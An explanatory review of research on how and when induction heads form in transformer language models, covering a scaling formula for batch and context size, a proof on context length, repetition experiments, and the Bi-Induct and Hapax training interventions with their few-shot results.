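With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9. Their product is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each. Three training runs with these settings and different random seeds averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens.

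Under the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads emerge by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. These effects help explain why published figures for when induction heads emerge range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

Model size made no significant difference to the number of updates needed. The 95% interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more, a small range compared with the effects of batch and context size. Olsson and colleagues also found that small and large models went through the jump at similar points in training.

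The correlation between predicted and observed tokens is 0.986, but this makes the formula look more precise than it is because both quantities contain the factor B × C, which runs from about 500 to 2 million. They would rise together even if the formula predicted the number of updates only roughly. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which models they left out, which is still good for a formula with three fitted numbers.

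The formula is least accurate when the context is long and the batch is small. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 2,048, it predicts 60 million tokens, but the three runs averaged about 94 million. Doubling the context size from 1,024 raised the token count by nearly 80% instead of the predicted 30%.

Aoyama and colleagues offer a possible reason. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, but also makes the matching token harder to find. The two benefits probably level off, after which the added difficulty dominates. If so, the formula holds only for moderate contexts, and extrapolating it to 100,000 tokens would be unwise.

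### A proof that points the other way

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* contains a proof that a longer context slows induction heads down. In its minimal task, the prompt lists n pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one item, and the model must give that item's label. The proof follows the three numbers that make up the induction head and counts each as learned when it reaches 1/2. They arrive in a fixed order:

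1. The output step learns to copy what the second layer retrieves. Before training, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer retrieves an average of the whole prompt. The correct label makes up a share of roughly 1/n of this average, which gives the model a slight reason to copy it. Learning this step takes time proportional to n.
2. The second layer learns to match the query item against the item that came with each label. At first the first layer passes only a faint trace of that item to the label's position, again about 1/n in strength. The pressure to learn the match is therefore proportional to 1/n², and this step takes time proportional to n².
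3. The first layer learns to attend from each label to its item. With the other two steps in place, the pressure is now strong, and this step follows quickly.

The total time is proportional to n², so doubling the number of pairs in the prompt quadruples it. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only these three numbers can change, that the vectors for different items and labels are orthogonal, and that the query always repeats the last item in the list. It also idealizes training as a smooth process that uses the exact average loss over all possible prompts.

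Time in this proof corresponds to the number of updates at a fixed learning rate. The theorem predicts that a longer context increases that number, but the formula gives a decrease, as seen in the language models. The difference probably arises because a language model learns from its prediction at every position, so doubling the context doubles the predictions per update. The minimal task has one prediction per prompt however long the list is, and the proof uses the exact average loss, so more text could not make an update more accurate. A longer list only makes the right pair harder to find, which is the effect that Aoyama and colleagues suspect takes over at long contexts.

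The order of learning also differs from what Hoogland and colleagues saw in a small language model, where previous-token heads began to form before induction heads. Attending to the previous token helps only with induction in the minimal task, but in real text it also helps with other things, such as joining the pieces of a split word, so it is useful even before induction heads form.

### How much repetition a model needs

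Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition by itself. They cut web text into pieces of 64 tokens and selected pieces so that the share with at least one repeated pair ranged from 30% to 100%. No induction heads formed at 30%. Above that, more repetition gave a steeper rise and a higher best score.

They conclude that repetition does not affect when the rise begins, but the evidence for this is weak. Across the seven runs with induction heads, the rank correlation between repetition and the point of emergence was −0.64 (p = 0.12). This suggests an earlier start with more repetition but is not statistically significant, and seven runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

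For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the token-pair statistics of web text and set its frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "violet anchor seven maple violet anchor maple violet", four of the eight tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.5. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before (the second "violet" by "anchor", the second "maple" by "violet"), so the reliability is also 0.5.

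They trained 60 models on different combinations. Reliability mattered more than frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. At a frequency of only 0.1, they formed whenever reliability was 0.3 or higher. A fitted curve gives the reliability at which the best head should score 0.5:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For a frequency of 0.1 this is about 0.37, and for 0.9 it is about 0.16.

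Natural text falls well short of this curve. In 64-token pieces of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, while the curve requires a reliability of about 0.30. Yet models trained on such pieces form induction heads, probably because repetition in real text is uneven. A name or a technical phrase repeats very reliably, while "the" is followed by something new nearly every time. In the artificial text, every token has the same chance of repeating its successor. The curve therefore describes the artificial text well but is a poor guide to whether a real corpus will produce induction heads.

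Models can copy from context without any head that passes the standard prefix-matching test. Aoyama and colleagues found this with another artificial dataset, in which they generated each token independently of the one before it and then added heavy repetition, with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. The best prefix-matching scores stayed low, but the models predicted repeated tokens well, and some heads strongly raised the logits of those tokens. The researchers do not know why, and suggest that these heads may use a different mechanism.

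### Adding copying exercises

If induction heads help models learn from examples, then extra training on copying might help too. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Its method, Bi-Induct, mixes artificial snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet has 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third chooses between the two orders at random.

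The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training, so on average there was one snippet for every four texts. All models of a given size had the same training budget, so the snippets took the place of some natural text. This raised perplexity on held-out text from 21.8 with natural text alone to about 26 with snippets at 0.13 billion parameters, and from 14.1 to 14.9 at 1 billion.

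According to the study's summary, Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity, but the detailed results support this only for the two smaller model sizes. At those sizes, high-scoring heads were two or three layers earlier in the network, and slightly more heads had positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone had its first clear peak in an earlier layer and 12 heads with positive scores, against 6 for the best model with snippets. All these measurements come from the end of training, so they do not show whether the snippets made induction heads form sooner.

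Few-shot results barely changed on 14 standard benchmarks, where natural-only training and the closest or best snippet version differed by at most 0.3 points at any size. On 19 simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the first item of a list, the models were about equal at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-only model was clearly better at 1 billion.

The researchers then removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, ranked by induction score, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. Each cell below gives the percentage change in few-shot accuracy on the simple tasks, first for the top-ranked heads and then for random ones:

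| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every model size, removing the top-ranked heads hurt the model trained only on natural text the most. The researchers conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the snippets produce more heads that can substitute for one another.

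Comparing against random removals weakens that conclusion. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing top-ranked heads did 10.4 points more damage than random removal in the natural-only model, but 14.1 points more in the model trained with forward copies. The natural-only model has the largest gap only at the other two sizes. At 0.13 billion, removing random heads improved the natural-only model by 17%, so the noise in these figures is about as large as the effects.

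The removals also exceed the stated "top 2%" of heads, because these models have only 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer and 2% of that is less than one head. The study's score plots use a minimum of one head per layer. If the removals did the same, they took out 12 of the smallest model's 144 heads (8%), including one from the first layer, where the two-head mechanism cannot operate.

Training on reversed copies had almost no effect on the heads it was meant to encourage. Copying a block backwards requires attending to the token before the current token's earlier occurrence. Scores for that behavior never rose above about 0.04 in any model, even those trained on reversed snippets.

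### Training without the reward for copying

The opposite experiment tries to prevent induction heads from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* introduces a training method called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method leaves the training text unchanged but omits the loss on every token that induction could predict. If "Privet Drive" appears twice, the second "Drive" is left out of the loss because the same pair occurred earlier, while the second "Privet" still counts because induction could not predict it.

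The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models with the same settings on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of the positions. A stricter variant also ignored pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which raised the share of ignored positions to 52.5%.

By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower for Hapax than for the ordinary model, and 89% lower for the stricter variant. A control run that ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random, ruled out the smaller amount of feedback as the cause. After 5,000 steps, the control model copied random tokens correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

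Prefix-matching scores were also lower in the Hapax model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point during training, and their scores rose suddenly and then declined. In the Hapax model, only one head scored above 0.8, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

Most of the Hapax model's remaining prefix-matching heads do not copy. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lower the probability of the correct token on repeated random sequences, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that the surviving scores partly reflect attention tendencies present before training. To test this, they took the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head from the ordinary model at training step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to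 0.122, and the heads whose scores rose most were among the highest-scoring at the end of training. The increase is very small compared with a score of 0.8.

The training objective could also explain why so many heads match prefixes and then suppress the match. After a second "Privet", the loss counts the next token only if it never followed "Privet" before. A model can therefore reduce its loss by working out that "Drive" came next last time and making it less likely. Hapax removes the reward for copying and also penalizes copying wherever the loss still counts.

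### What survived without copying

The researchers tested the models on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers the model must produce itself, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks, the answer to the question can still appear in the examples by chance, because there are few possible answers. In a second version of the test, no example shared the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

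| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithmic | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| 4 linguistic | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| 11 knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| 8 translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 3 sentence-level | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Over all 34 tasks, the Hapax model does about as well as the ordinary one in the standard test and better when the answer is excluded. The second comparison is biased in its favor. For a task with only two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, excluding the right answer means all five examples carry the wrong one. A model that uses the examples sensibly will then tend to answer wrongly, which gives an advantage to a model trained not to copy.

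The linguistic and translation tasks give a cleaner comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes their results, so copying cannot have helped much. The Hapax model scored higher on both, though translation accuracy was very low for both models. On the sentence-level tasks, which have few labels, suppressing copying cut standard accuracy from 39.2% to 9.4%. Accuracy also fell on tasks that require picking an answer out of the prompt. The Hapax model could still infer a task from examples and produce a new answer.

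Yin and Steinhardt proposed that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that function-vector heads still develop under Hapax and still matter for these tasks, and that few-shot ability appears at about the same point in training as in the ordinary model. A burst of strong induction heads is therefore not a necessary first stage. Weak prefix matching survived, however, so the experiment cannot rule out a role for a much smaller amount of it.

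The loss-difference score behaved differently from few-shot accuracy. It jumped as usual in the ordinary model but got worse during training in the Hapax model, as one would expect from a model that learns to avoid repeating itself. The researchers then recalculated the score using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The ordinary model's score no longer jumped suddenly, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the jump that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads is therefore a gain in copying.

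The main results come from one run of each model, but two further runs with other seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy is low on many of the tasks, so a difference that appears only in more capable models could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether a high score is needed, and whether it is enough

Smeared keys make induction easier to learn and bring the gain from context, measured as a loss difference, to models that lacked it. Hapax suppresses copying and removes that gain. Together these results are better evidence than either alone, because the two interventions are unlikely to have side effects that change the loss difference in opposite directions. Hapax also gives good evidence that few-shot tasks with new answers don't need the usual set of high-scoring heads, at least at around a billion parameters.

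Heads with high prefix-matching scores are not strictly necessary, even for copying. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on heavily repetitive artificial text, and these models copied well although no head scored high. But that text was very unlike language, and in every experiment on natural text, models that copied well had high-scoring heads.

Bi-Induct is the only one of these experiments designed to improve few-shot learning by raising the score, and it found no consistent gain. However, its natural-only models already had induction heads, some of which scored close to 1 at the two smaller sizes. The experiment shows that additional induction activity does not help, but it leaves open whether a model's first few induction heads do.

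The Hapax model is more direct evidence that a high score is not enough to identify an induction head. Most of its ten highest-scoring heads suppress the expected token, so a researcher who counted them as induction heads would get the sign of their effect wrong.
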